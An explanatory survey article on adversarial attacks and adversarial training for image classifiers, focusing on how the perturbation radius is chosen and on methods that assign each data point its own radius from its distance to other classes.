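# Adversarial attacks and training with a perturbation limit set for each data point

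## How attacks and adversarial training use a fixed radius

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes each pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice, and a classifier that had recognised the image now mislabels it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The main defence, adversarial training, is to generate such examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly.

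A perturbation usually counts as small if it moves the input by at most ε, a single number called the radius. All the inputs within that distance form the neighbourhood of the original. Most attacks and defences use one radius for a whole dataset, so a clear photograph and an ambiguous one get the same limit. A smaller body of research keeps most of the standard methods but gives each data point its own radius, based on how densely the dataset covers the surrounding region and how near another class lies.

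A classifier with parameters θ takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and outputs a label. For an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072, and each value is usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A loss function L(θ, x, y) is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct label y. Ordinary training calculates how the loss varies with θ and adjusts θ to lower the loss. An attacker keeps θ fixed and calculates the input gradient ∇ₓL, a list of d numbers giving the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases.

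### Two ways to measure a change

An attack adds a change δ to an input. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. Its Euclidean norm, or ℓ2 norm, is its ordinary length, √(Σ δᵢ²). An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change each of the image's 3,072 values by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The neighbourhood is a cube centred on the original image when the radius is ℓ∞, and a ball when it is Euclidean.

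The longest change inside the cube moves every value by the full ε and has Euclidean length √(dε²) = ε√d, which is about 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses this factor to compare the two kinds of attack, setting the Euclidean limit at √d times the ℓ∞ limit. The two neighbourhoods still differ a good deal, because the ball of radius 1.74 contains the whole cube and also images in which one or two values have changed from their minimum to their maximum.

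The radii in common use do not follow the conversion. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, tests CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and, separately, at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. The corners of the ℓ∞ cube are about three and a half times as far from the center as the surface of the Euclidean ball, but the ball lets a single value change by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A radius therefore conveys very little unless its norm is also given.

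### One gradient step, or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs one gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The formula follows from treating the loss as a linear function of the input near x. A change δ then raises the loss by Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the i-th entry of the gradient. If each δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε, the sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and the loss rises by ε Σ |gᵢ|. The corresponding step under a Euclidean limit is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which changes each input value in proportion to gᵢ, so the values that affect the loss most change the most.

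The sum also explains why tiny changes can do so much damage. For a CIFAR-10 image with a radius of 8/255, it is about 96 times the average size of a gradient entry, although no input value changes by more than 0.031. With more input values, the change can have a larger effect on the loss while its ℓ∞ norm stays the same. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

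Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.25, FGSM made an ordinary network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images. Training with random noise barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on FGSM examples cut the error rate to 17.9%.

A neural network's loss is not really a straight line, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

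x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns any point outside the neighbourhood to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, projecting means clipping each value separately. If a pixel started at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, a value of 0.54 is clipped to 0.53. Under a Euclidean limit, projecting means shrinking the whole change until its length is ε. The attack usually starts from a random point in the neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, both on the 0–255 scale, so the steps can move a pixel value up to 14 units across an allowed range 16 units wide.

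Both attacks also finish by clipping pixel values to the valid range, so a pixel that is already white cannot get brighter. The actual change can therefore be smaller than the nominal radius, which is why *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the sizes of changes measured after this clipping.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the neighbourhood, but there is empirical evidence that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They could not rule out isolated worse points that gradient-based search does not reach. Because an attack can miss such points, the robust accuracy it measures (the share of inputs still classified correctly within the radius) is only an upper bound on the true figure. Other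 attacks drop the fixed limit and look for the smallest change that succeeds.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the aim is to find

min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

where E is the average over data points x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. In practice, the training program takes a batch of data, runs PGD on each data point against the current parameters, keeps the original labels, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs. It then moves to the next batch, where the attack faces a slightly different model. A theorem by Danskin justifies using the gradient at the worst point in this way, though only for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural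 networks offer neither, but the training loss falls steadily all the same.

Adversarial training makes networks much more robust but falls well short of solving the problem. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, robust accuracy was 89.3% even under 100 steps with 20 restarts. These were early results, but Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, still describe the min-max method as the standard for comparing new defences. They say it takes roughly K times as much computation as ordinary training when the attack takes K steps.

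Training with FGSM alone avoids that extra computation but can fail badly. In *SORA*, a paper on fast adversarial training, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a network this way on PathMNIST, a medical dataset of colour tissue images. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0.42%, compared with 35.54% for their own single-step method. They attribute part of the failure to the fixed size of the training step. In one model trained at 8/255, accuracy under FGSM stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The model had adapted to perturbations of about the size used in training and remained weak against smaller ones. Multi-step attacks help because they also cover points between the original input and the full perturbation, and varying the step size helps too.

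### The true class boundary and the decision boundary

In the formulas above, the label y never changes, so training treats every input in the neighbourhood of x as a member of x's class. Goodfellow and colleagues liken this to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points. Whether the copied label is right depends on the true class boundary, where the correct label changes. This boundary is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes.

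Suppose each input is a single number, and the correct label is A below 5 and B above it. A model switches from A to B too early, at 4. One data point is at 3.5 and has label A. A radius of 1 allows an attack to move it to 4.2, where the model predicts B but the correct label is still A. This is an adversarial example, and training on it pushes the model's decision boundary towards 5. A radius of 2 also allows a move to 5.2, where the model correctly predicts B. This still counts as a successful attack, because the prediction differs from the original label. Training on that point teaches the model to predict A at 5.2, which is wrong. If training succeeds completely, the model will predict A up to 5.5.

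A changed prediction is an error only if the true class stayed the same. The usual definition assumes that it did. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for instance, requires only that the prediction differ from the label y and that the perturbation δ stay within the radius ε. The assumption is safe when the radius is small enough, but the definition includes no check for whether the radius is too large.

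Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the assumption that an image's true class stays the same within the radius can fail at radii used in practice. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns an MNIST "3" into a "5", but overly robust models still classify it as a "3". They also took 100 test digits, searched the neighbourhood of each for an image of another class, and asked people to label the results. At the standard ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, people gave a new label to 21% of the images found by an automated search and 26% of those made by hand. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Because the searches were designed to find changes of class, these rates do not measure how often PGD produces one, but they show that such images exist within the radius for a sizeable share of digits.

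### How researchers choose the radius

Some limits on the radius follow from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore smaller changes. Mądry and colleagues noted that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the label. Researchers mostly follow convention when choosing a radius from the wide range between these limits.

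The usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Most of the CIFAR-10 results collected in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) use it, although 4/255 and 16/255 also appear. The ImageNet results in the same paper use radii from 2/255 to at least 16/255. Croce and colleagues took the RobustBench radii from earlier work and explain that these values are meant to leave the true label of every input unchanged. That is the right criterion, but they give no measurement of whether the values meet it.

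There is some evidence that 8/255 is high. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that it is unrealistically strong. They tested AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench scores, against a simple detector that uses the frequencies in an image. One version of the detector caught every AutoAttack example on CIFAR-10 but missed 53% of those from DeepFool, an attack designed to find the smallest change. However, a change can be easy to detect without altering the image's correct class. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) provides a more direct test, using a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. People also misclassified many of the altered images that this model got wrong. Some of the errors that the benchmark counts against a model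 are therefore on images with no clear right answer.

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) write that, to the best of their knowledge, radii in their field have been chosen arbitrarily for each dataset. They propose training an ordinary random forest, then searching for the radius at which attacks turn about 10% of its correct predictions into errors. This makes the choice repeatable, but the radius depends on one model's decision boundary rather than the true class boundary, and every data point still gets the same radius.

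Researchers sometimes change the radius out of concern for true labels. Teymourian and colleagues cut it to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images of human kidney cells, partly to avoid accidentally changing the true label. They kept 8/255 for their other five datasets. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 as its main setting and finds slightly lower test accuracy for robust models trained at 8/255.

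| Dataset | Values per image | ℓ∞ radius | Longest Euclidean change (ε√d) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.40 | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | Croce and colleagues |
| ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | Croce and colleagues |
| PathMNIST | 2,352 | 8/255 | 1.52 | Teymourian and colleagues |
| TissueMNIST | 784 | 3/255 | 0.33 | Teymourian and colleagues |

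MNIST and TissueMNIST images have the same number of values, but the largest change allowed is about 25 times as large for MNIST. Some gap is reasonable, because a black-and-white digit can tolerate far more change than a faint grey cell. The radius for PathMNIST is harder to explain, because Teymourian and colleagues describe the classes in both PathMNIST and TissueMNIST as closer together than those of CIFAR-10, but only TissueMNIST has a smaller radius than CIFAR-10.

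## Why one radius cannot suit every data point

Two data points with different labels can share a radius only if they are at least twice that radius apart. If they are closer, their neighbourhoods overlap, and any label a classifier gives to an input in the overlap is wrong for at least one of the two points. The closest pair with different labels therefore limits the radius for the whole dataset, even if other points have room for a larger one.

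*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) illustrates the problem with three points, A, B and C. A and B have different labels and lie close together, while C is far from any point of the other class. At a large radius, the neighbourhoods of A and B intersect, so no classifier can be accurate and robust at both. A smaller radius removes the overlap, but it also allows a classifier to place its decision boundary just outside C's small neighbourhood, even though a more distant boundary would resist much larger attacks there.

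A radius that is too large puts wrong labels into the training data, and this can happen even when the most likely label stays the same. Suppose 90% of people would call an image a cat, but only 60% would after an attack alters it. The labels assigned to the altered image still reflect the 90%. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that such a mismatch always means some of the assigned labels are wrong. Perturbations that leave the true label probabilities unchanged do not add this noise.

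### The margin rate

In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) determine how large a radius can be before accuracy and robustness conflict, for two classes and a known data distribution. They start from the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on that distribution. In empty regions, where predictions do not affect accuracy, they give each location the label of the nearer class.

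The margin rate Φ(ε) is the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within ε of this classifier's decision boundary. In symbols, with h for the Bayes classifier,

Φ(ε) = P( h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z with ‖z − x‖ < ε )

As ε shrinks, Φ(ε) falls towards zero, and faster if the data thin out near the boundary. If a clean gap separates the classes, Φ(ε) is exactly zero once ε is small enough. Chowdhury and Urner call such a distribution strongly separable.

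Their first theorem concerns two kinds of error. A classifier's ordinary error is the probability that it mislabels a data point. Its robust error is the probability that it gives a wrong label somewhere in the point's neighbourhood, which includes the point itself. Suppose that Φ(ε) is at most some small number τ. Then the most accurate classifier has a robust error within τ of the lowest possible, and the classifier with the lowest robust error has an ordinary error within τ of the lowest possible. (Chowdhury and Urner write r for the radius and ε for this tolerance.)

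The proof is short. Let L be the ordinary error of the Bayes classifier. Its robust error can exceed L only because of points near its boundary, so the excess is at most τ. No classifier's robust error is below its own ordinary error, and no ordinary error is below L. Together these facts give

L ≤ lowest robust error ≤ robust error of the Bayes classifier ≤ L + τ

The classifier with the lowest robust error has an ordinary error no greater than its robust error, so its ordinary error is at most L + τ.

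If every input has one fixed correct label, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one also agree on all but a share τ of the data, but with noisy labels they may disagree on more. Chowdhury and Urner describe data spread over two separate rectangles, side by side. In the upper half of each, one label is slightly more likely than the other, and in the lower half it is slightly less likely. The most accurate classifier draws a horizontal boundary through both rectangles, which leaves many data points exposed to attack. The most robust one puts its boundary in the empty gap between the rectangles. Its error is only slightly higher, but the two classifiers disagree on half the data.

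### When the radius is too large or too small

A mismatched radius can do far more damage than this. In another of their proofs, half the data sit at a point x₀ with label 0 and half at x₁ with label 1, and the distance between the points is less than the radius. The most accurate classifier labels both points correctly, so its ordinary error is 0, but its robust error is 1 because each point's neighbourhood contains the other point. A classifier that always answers 0 is wrong on half the data, but its robust error is also only 1/2, the lowest any classifier can achieve. The most accurate classifier and the most robust one therefore label half the data differently. More data does not help, since a learning method that converges to one cannot converge to the other.

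In that proof, the radius is more than twice what the data allow. Chowdhury and Urner add that a radius only slightly above the limit in their theorem can have the same effect, even with fixed labels and a clean gap between the classes. Two points one unit apart show how:

- Up to a radius of 0.5, a boundary halfway between the points is both accurate and robust.
- Between 0.5 and 1, the neighbourhoods overlap, and no classifier has a robust error below 1/2. The constant classifier reaches 1/2, but so does an accurate one whose boundary lies right beside one of the points.
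- Above 1, the constant classifier has the lower robust error.

At a radius of 0.51, training that minimises robust error may produce a classifier that is wrong half the time, and at 1.01 it always will if the minimisation is perfect.

Even a radius small enough for every point can be too small for some of them. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with two pairs of points, in which the upper and lower points have different labels. The left-hand pair is at (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1), and the right-hand pair is at (1, 0.9) and (1, 2). The left-hand points are 0.2 apart, so the largest common radius is 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 allows this radius around all four points, but passes only 0.1 from the lower right point. A boundary that steps up to height 1.45 between the pairs would stay 0.55 away from both right-hand points. At a fixed radius of 0.1, both boundaries have a robust error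 of zero, so training does not favour the better one.

Chowdhury and Urner conclude that robustness should be a local requirement, matched to the data around each point. In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), they develop this argument into guidance for choosing a radius from the data.

### How a fixed radius moves the learned boundary

These examples use data with gaps between the classes. Where the classes blend into each other, any boundary between them has to pass through data, and a fixed radius affects where it goes. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves how far the boundary can move when there are two classes and the classifier can take any shape. It measures the Hausdorff distance between the region that the Bayes classifier assigns to one class and the region that minimises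 robust error at radius ε. This distance is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other region.

This distance is at most Cε if the Bayes boundary is smooth and at most C√ε if it has corners. The constant C depends on the data, the norm and the number of input values, but not on ε, and it can differ between the two cases. At ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, so if the constants were equal, the bound for a boundary with corners would be ten times as large. Which shapes count as smooth depends on the norm, and under an ℓ∞ limit the smaller bound applies even to a cube. The theorem also requires that there be some data everywhere and that the difference in density between the classes grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

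The boundary moves because a shorter one exposes fewer data points. An attack of radius ε succeeds against points within ε of the boundary, and the probability that a point lies in this strip is roughly 2ε times the length of the boundary times the density of the data. Shortening the boundary lowers that probability but causes some errors on unperturbed data. When one class occupies a disc, the best robust classifier uses a slightly smaller disc, with the radius reduced by an amount proportional to ε.

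If the classifier rounds off the tip of a V-shaped corner, cutting it back by a distance r, exposure falls by an amount proportional to εr. Ordinary errors rise in proportion to r³, because the removed area is proportional to r² and the density difference there is proportional to r. The drop in exposure and the rise in errors balance when r is about √ε. Morris and colleagues offer these calculations as heuristic evidence that nobody can improve the two rates much.

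The theorem partly supports using a fixed radius. Earlier work had found problems in which no linear classifier could be both accurate and robust, but Morris and colleagues show that flexible classifiers lose only a limited amount of geometric accuracy, and that this loss vanishes as ε shrinks. In practice, though, ε stays above zero, and the same value applies along smooth stretches and at corners.

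For a smooth boundary, the guarantee for finite datasets also requires a number of samples that grows slightly faster than ε^(−2d), where d is the number of input values. With ten input values and ε = 0.1, that is about 10²⁰ samples, ignoring constant factors. The theorem therefore gives no practical guarantee for images with thousands of values.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) splits the extra error under a fixed-radius attack into the extra error present without an attack and a term for how exposed the decision boundary is. In the worst case, some of the error due to the attack remains even when the distribution is fully known, so more data would not remove it. Making the boundary less exposed can also reduce accuracy on unattacked data.

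There is some evidence of a similar effect in deep networks. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* reports that, in certain directions, adversarial training pushes the decision boundary farther from the data than is warranted, which lowers accuracy. The paper proposes adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data to correct this.

### How far apart the classes are in image datasets

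This matters little if real classes are far enough apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether they are. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from every image to the nearest training image with a different label in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet with nine classes). They repeated the measurement after assigning the labels at random.

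| Dataset | Radius used for comparison | Smallest distance | Half the smallest distance | Average distance | Smallest distance with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.990 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.479 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.264 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.492 | 0.000 |

These are distances between training images. The smallest distances from test images to training images of another class are slightly larger, ranging from 0.110 for SVHN to 0.812 for MNIST. Half the smallest distance exceeds the radius in every dataset, so no two neighbourhoods with different labels overlap.

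Yang and colleagues then prove that such a gap is enough for perfect accuracy and robustness. Their classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. A data point is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2ε from every other. After a change of size ε, it is at most ε from its own class and at least ε from the rest, so the prediction can stay correct. Building this classifier requires knowing the full extent of each class, and a finite dataset does not contain that information.

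Yang and colleagues also checked that ordinary neural networks can represent a solution. When they let a network train on the CIFAR-10 test images as well, it reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images at a radius of 0.031. When only the training images were used, adversarial training gave 83.51% clean accuracy and 43.51% robust accuracy on the test images, although robust accuracy on the training images was about 93%. The network could fit the neighbourhoods it had seen but did poorly on new ones, so conflicting labels in the training set were not the main obstacle at this radius. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

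This is good evidence against frequent overlaps at the usual radii, but there are exceptions. Yang and colleagues left out a handful of images before calculating the smallest distances. One SVHN image appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and three Restricted ImageNet images are labelled both as a cat and as a dog. The distance between such copies is zero, so no positive radius suits them. Yang and colleagues also left out a few very noisy images, including one with a clearly wrong label.

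The averages suggest the opposite problem, a radius that is too small. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to another class is more than twice the smallest, and half the average is 0.24, nearly eight times the usual radius. On SVHN, the average is almost three times the smallest. If these distances are a fair guide to the room available for perturbation, a fixed radius leaves most of it unused.

The results with random labels give a reason to doubt that the measured distances reflect how separate the classes are. The smallest distances are larger with the real labels, as Yang and colleagues point out, but the average for CIFAR-10 barely changes, from 0.479 to 0.476. Even with random labels, the smallest distance is about four times the usual radius, so a dataset with meaningless classes would pass the same test. ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel that differs most, and two photographs nearly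 always differ a lot in at least one pixel. Much of the measured separation therefore comes from how thinly 50,000 training images cover a space of 3,072 dimensions, whatever their classes.

### Images that change class within the radius

Tramèr and colleagues searched the space between the collected images for what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, inputs altered enough to change the true class without changing the model's prediction.

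People relabelled between 21% and 88% of the altered MNIST digits at ℓ∞ radii of 0.3 and 0.4. An image counted as relabelled only if at least 70% of the people who saw it chose the same new digit. All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered images, so confusion over the original digits cannot explain the result.

Robust models did worse on these images than undefended ones. When people relabelled images from the automated search at a perturbation limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. The sample has only 21 images, but the difference at 0.4 is in the same direction.

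A model with a mathematical guarantee fared no better. Its developers had proved that it classifies at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images from the automated search at that radius, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time. On 50 handmade images, its predictions matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label still applies to every image within the radius.

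Both sets of findings can be true. They differ partly because Yang and colleagues compared MNIST distances with a radius of 0.1, a third of the standard value. A radius of 0.4 would fail their test, because twice 0.4 is more than 0.737. But a radius of 0.3 would pass, and people relabelled images at that radius too.

The rest of the difference comes from what each group measured. The distance from an image to the nearest collected image of another class is only an upper limit on its distance to the true class boundary, which lies somewhere between the two images, not necessarily halfway. The gap between these distances is especially wide in MNIST because its digits are centred and straightened. For their automated search, Tramèr and colleagues rotated training digits of another class by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to six pixels, and also sheared and resized them. They then altered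 the test digit towards a close match. The transformed digits are still valid digits, but Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain the resulting images.

This also explains how a model can score well at a radius that is too large, since the data contains no examples that contradict what it has learned. The number of bright pixels, for example, is probably a poor guide to whether a handwritten digit is an 8, but it works fairly well on MNIST and still works after changes of 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the attack used in training, high robust accuracy at large radii became harder to reach, and the models agreed with people more often. Models trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

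The evidence for colour photographs is less direct. Half the smallest distance on CIFAR-10 is 0.106, or about 27/255, yet Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. Even at the usual radius of 8/255, which is much smaller, some altered images have no clear right answer. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* describes such images as invalid and predicts that models will never classify some of them correctly, however much computing power goes into training. It calls for attacks that take validity into account. Some of these small, blurry photographs may have been hard to recognise before the attack, in which case they need a smaller radius than the rest.

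Tramèr and colleagues give a formal definition of the limit that a radius should respect. For an input x with label y, it is the size of the smallest change that turns x into a recognisable member of another class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : the true class of x + δ is some class other than y }

Changes that make an image unrecognisable do not count as adversarial attacks. The perturbation limit can differ from one input to the next, and calculating it requires knowing the true class of every nearby input. Later methods estimate it from the distance to other classes and the density of the data.

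Even the exact value would not be enough, because a change of the same size can alter what an image shows in one direction and not in another. In an example from ImageNet, a change of Euclidean length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A radius below 19 excludes the pineapple, but it also excludes the harmless noise, so a model can meet the requirement and still fail on an image that looks unchanged. A different measure of distance could fix this in principle, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of another is as hard as the classification task itself.

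## Measuring how far each point lies from another class

The distance from a data point to the true class boundary is unknown, but a labelled dataset offers a substitute: the distance to the nearest data point with a different label. Chowdhury and Urner base their per-sample radii on this other-class distance. For a data point x with label y in a dataset S, it is

ρ(x, y) = min { ‖xᵢ − x‖ : (xᵢ, yᵢ) is in S and yᵢ ≠ y }

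If every point in S has the same label, the minimum does not exist, and ρ is set to infinity or to the diameter of the space.

### The c-adaptive expansion

Chowdhury and Urner replace each point in a dataset S with a ball of radius c · ρ(x, y) and give every input in the ball the point's label. The constant c is the same for the whole dataset. They call the resulting collection of balls the c-adaptive robust expansion of S.

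If c is at most 1/2, balls around points with different labels cannot overlap. If two such points are a distance D apart, neither point's other-class distance can exceed D, so neither radius can exceed D/2. An input inside both balls would be less than D/2 from each point, so by the triangle inequality the points would be less than D apart, which is a contradiction.

Chowdhury and Urner suggest that the shape of the classes sometimes allows a larger c without conflicting labels, and they use 2/3 in their experiments. At that value some balls must overlap, because the two closest data points with different labels are each other's nearest neighbours from another class, and both of their balls extend past the midpoint between them. In two dimensions, about 7% of each ball is nearer to the other point than to its own centre.

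Their example with two pairs of points shows what the expansion changes. At c = 1/2, the radii are:

| Data point | Class | Nearest point of the other class | Other-class distance | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | lower | (−1, 1.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1.1) | upper | (−1, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | lower | (1, 2) | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| (1, 2) | upper | (1, 0.9) | 1.1 | 0.55 |

The horizontal boundary at height 1 satisfies a fixed radius of 0.1 but not the per-sample radii, because it cuts through the ball around (1, 0.9). The boundary that steps up to 1.45 on the right satisfies all four.

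Chowdhury and Urner score a classifier by the fraction of data points whose ball contains at least one input that the classifier labels incorrectly. They call this fraction the empirical adaptive robust loss. It is 1/4 for the horizontal boundary and 0 for the stepped one.

This loss is a substitute for an ideal that nobody can compute, in which a classifier keeps its prediction constant around each point for as far as the Bayes classifier does. The Bayes classifier meets that requirement automatically, so its robust error equals its ordinary error and the two no longer conflict.

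### Training on points drawn from the balls

Chowdhury and Urner also use the expansion to create training data. For each data point, they draw m random inputs uniformly from its ball and give them the point's label. Any learning method can then train on the enlarged dataset. Unlike adversarial training, this does not require searching for the worst input.

Extra data with the wrong labels could prevent a method from converging to the most accurate classifier. Chowdhury and Urner conjecture that this never happens at c ≤ 1/2, and they prove it for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point. Their proof uses whole balls at c = 1/2, and they state that it also holds for any number of random points. The proof assumes two classes, noise-free labels, and input values between 0 and 1.

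Let r be the largest radius at which the margin rate, the share of data within r of the Bayes classifier's boundary, is at most ε. With probability at least 1 − p, the classifier's error is at most 2ε if the number of samples is

n ≥ (3√d / r)^d / (e · ε · p)

where e ≈ 2.718. (The theorem as printed has ε in place of e and gives the error as ε. The proof arrives at e, and it bounds two kinds of mistake by ε each.)

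The proof divides the input space into (3√d / r)^d cubes, each with a diagonal of r/3. A mistake on a test input x can occur when x's cube contains no training data, which becomes rare as the dataset grows. It can also occur when the cube contains training data. If any of those training points has the opposite label from x, then x is within r/3 of the other class.

Otherwise there is a training point a in the cube with the correct label, and x is at least as near to the ball of some point b with the wrong label. Let R be the radius of that ball. The input in the ball nearest to x is within r/3 of x and so within 2r/3 of a, which means the distance from a to b is at most 2r/3 + R. That distance is also at least 2R, because R is half of b's other-class distance. So R is at most 2r/3, and b is within r of x. Such inputs x are close to the boundary, and by the choice of r they make up at most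 ε of the data.

The number of cubes makes the guarantee useless for high-dimensional data. With r, ε and p all equal to 0.1, the formula requires about 66,000 samples for two-dimensional data and about 2 × 10²¹ for ten-dimensional data.

Part of this growth comes from measuring distance with the Euclidean norm. According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), if some classifier is robust on the data at an ℓ∞ radius of r, about 37 · (1/r)^d samples are enough for a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier to reach an average robust accuracy of 99% at half that radius. The paper notes that a Euclidean guarantee might need on the order of C^d · d^(d/2) samples for some constant C, and the factor d^(d/2) also appears in Chowdhury and Urner's formula. For images, even the smaller number is far more samples than anyone could collect.

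Chowdhury and Urner also tested the augmentation on small neural networks, using five synthetic datasets, in which the points lie along curves in the plane, and six real ones. In the synthetic tests, they added four random points for each of 1,000 training points. They compared c = 2/3 against no augmentation and against fixed radii from 0.1 to as much as 16. To estimate the adaptive robust loss, they drew ten random inputs from a ball around each test point whose radius was half the point's other-class distance. The table gives percentages, and the fixed-radius columns show the lowest value that any fixed radius achieved.

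| Dataset | Error, no augmentation | Error, best fixed radius | Error, per-sample radii | Adaptive loss, no augmentation | Adaptive loss, best fixed radius | Adaptive loss, per-sample radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sines | 10.4 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| S-figure | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| NNN | 21.2 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 38.4 | 19.7 | 9.0 |
| Circles | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 44.8 | 17.8 | 25.4 |
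| Boxes | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 34.3 | 22.3 | 20.8 |
| Iris | 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Breast cancer | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 13.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Banknotes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Heart disease | 16.3 | 20.9 | 14.0 | 34.7 | 37.9 | 36.0 |
| Immunotherapy | 18.5 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 26.3 | 23.3 | 17.4 |
| Parkinson's | 6.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 16.3 |

Per-sample radii gave the lowest error, or tied for it, on every dataset except S-figure, where a fixed radius of 0.1 was slightly better. This is a good result because the per-sample method needed no search and was compared with the best of several fixed radii. The adaptive loss was less consistent, and on the heart disease and Parkinson's datasets the network without augmentation did best.

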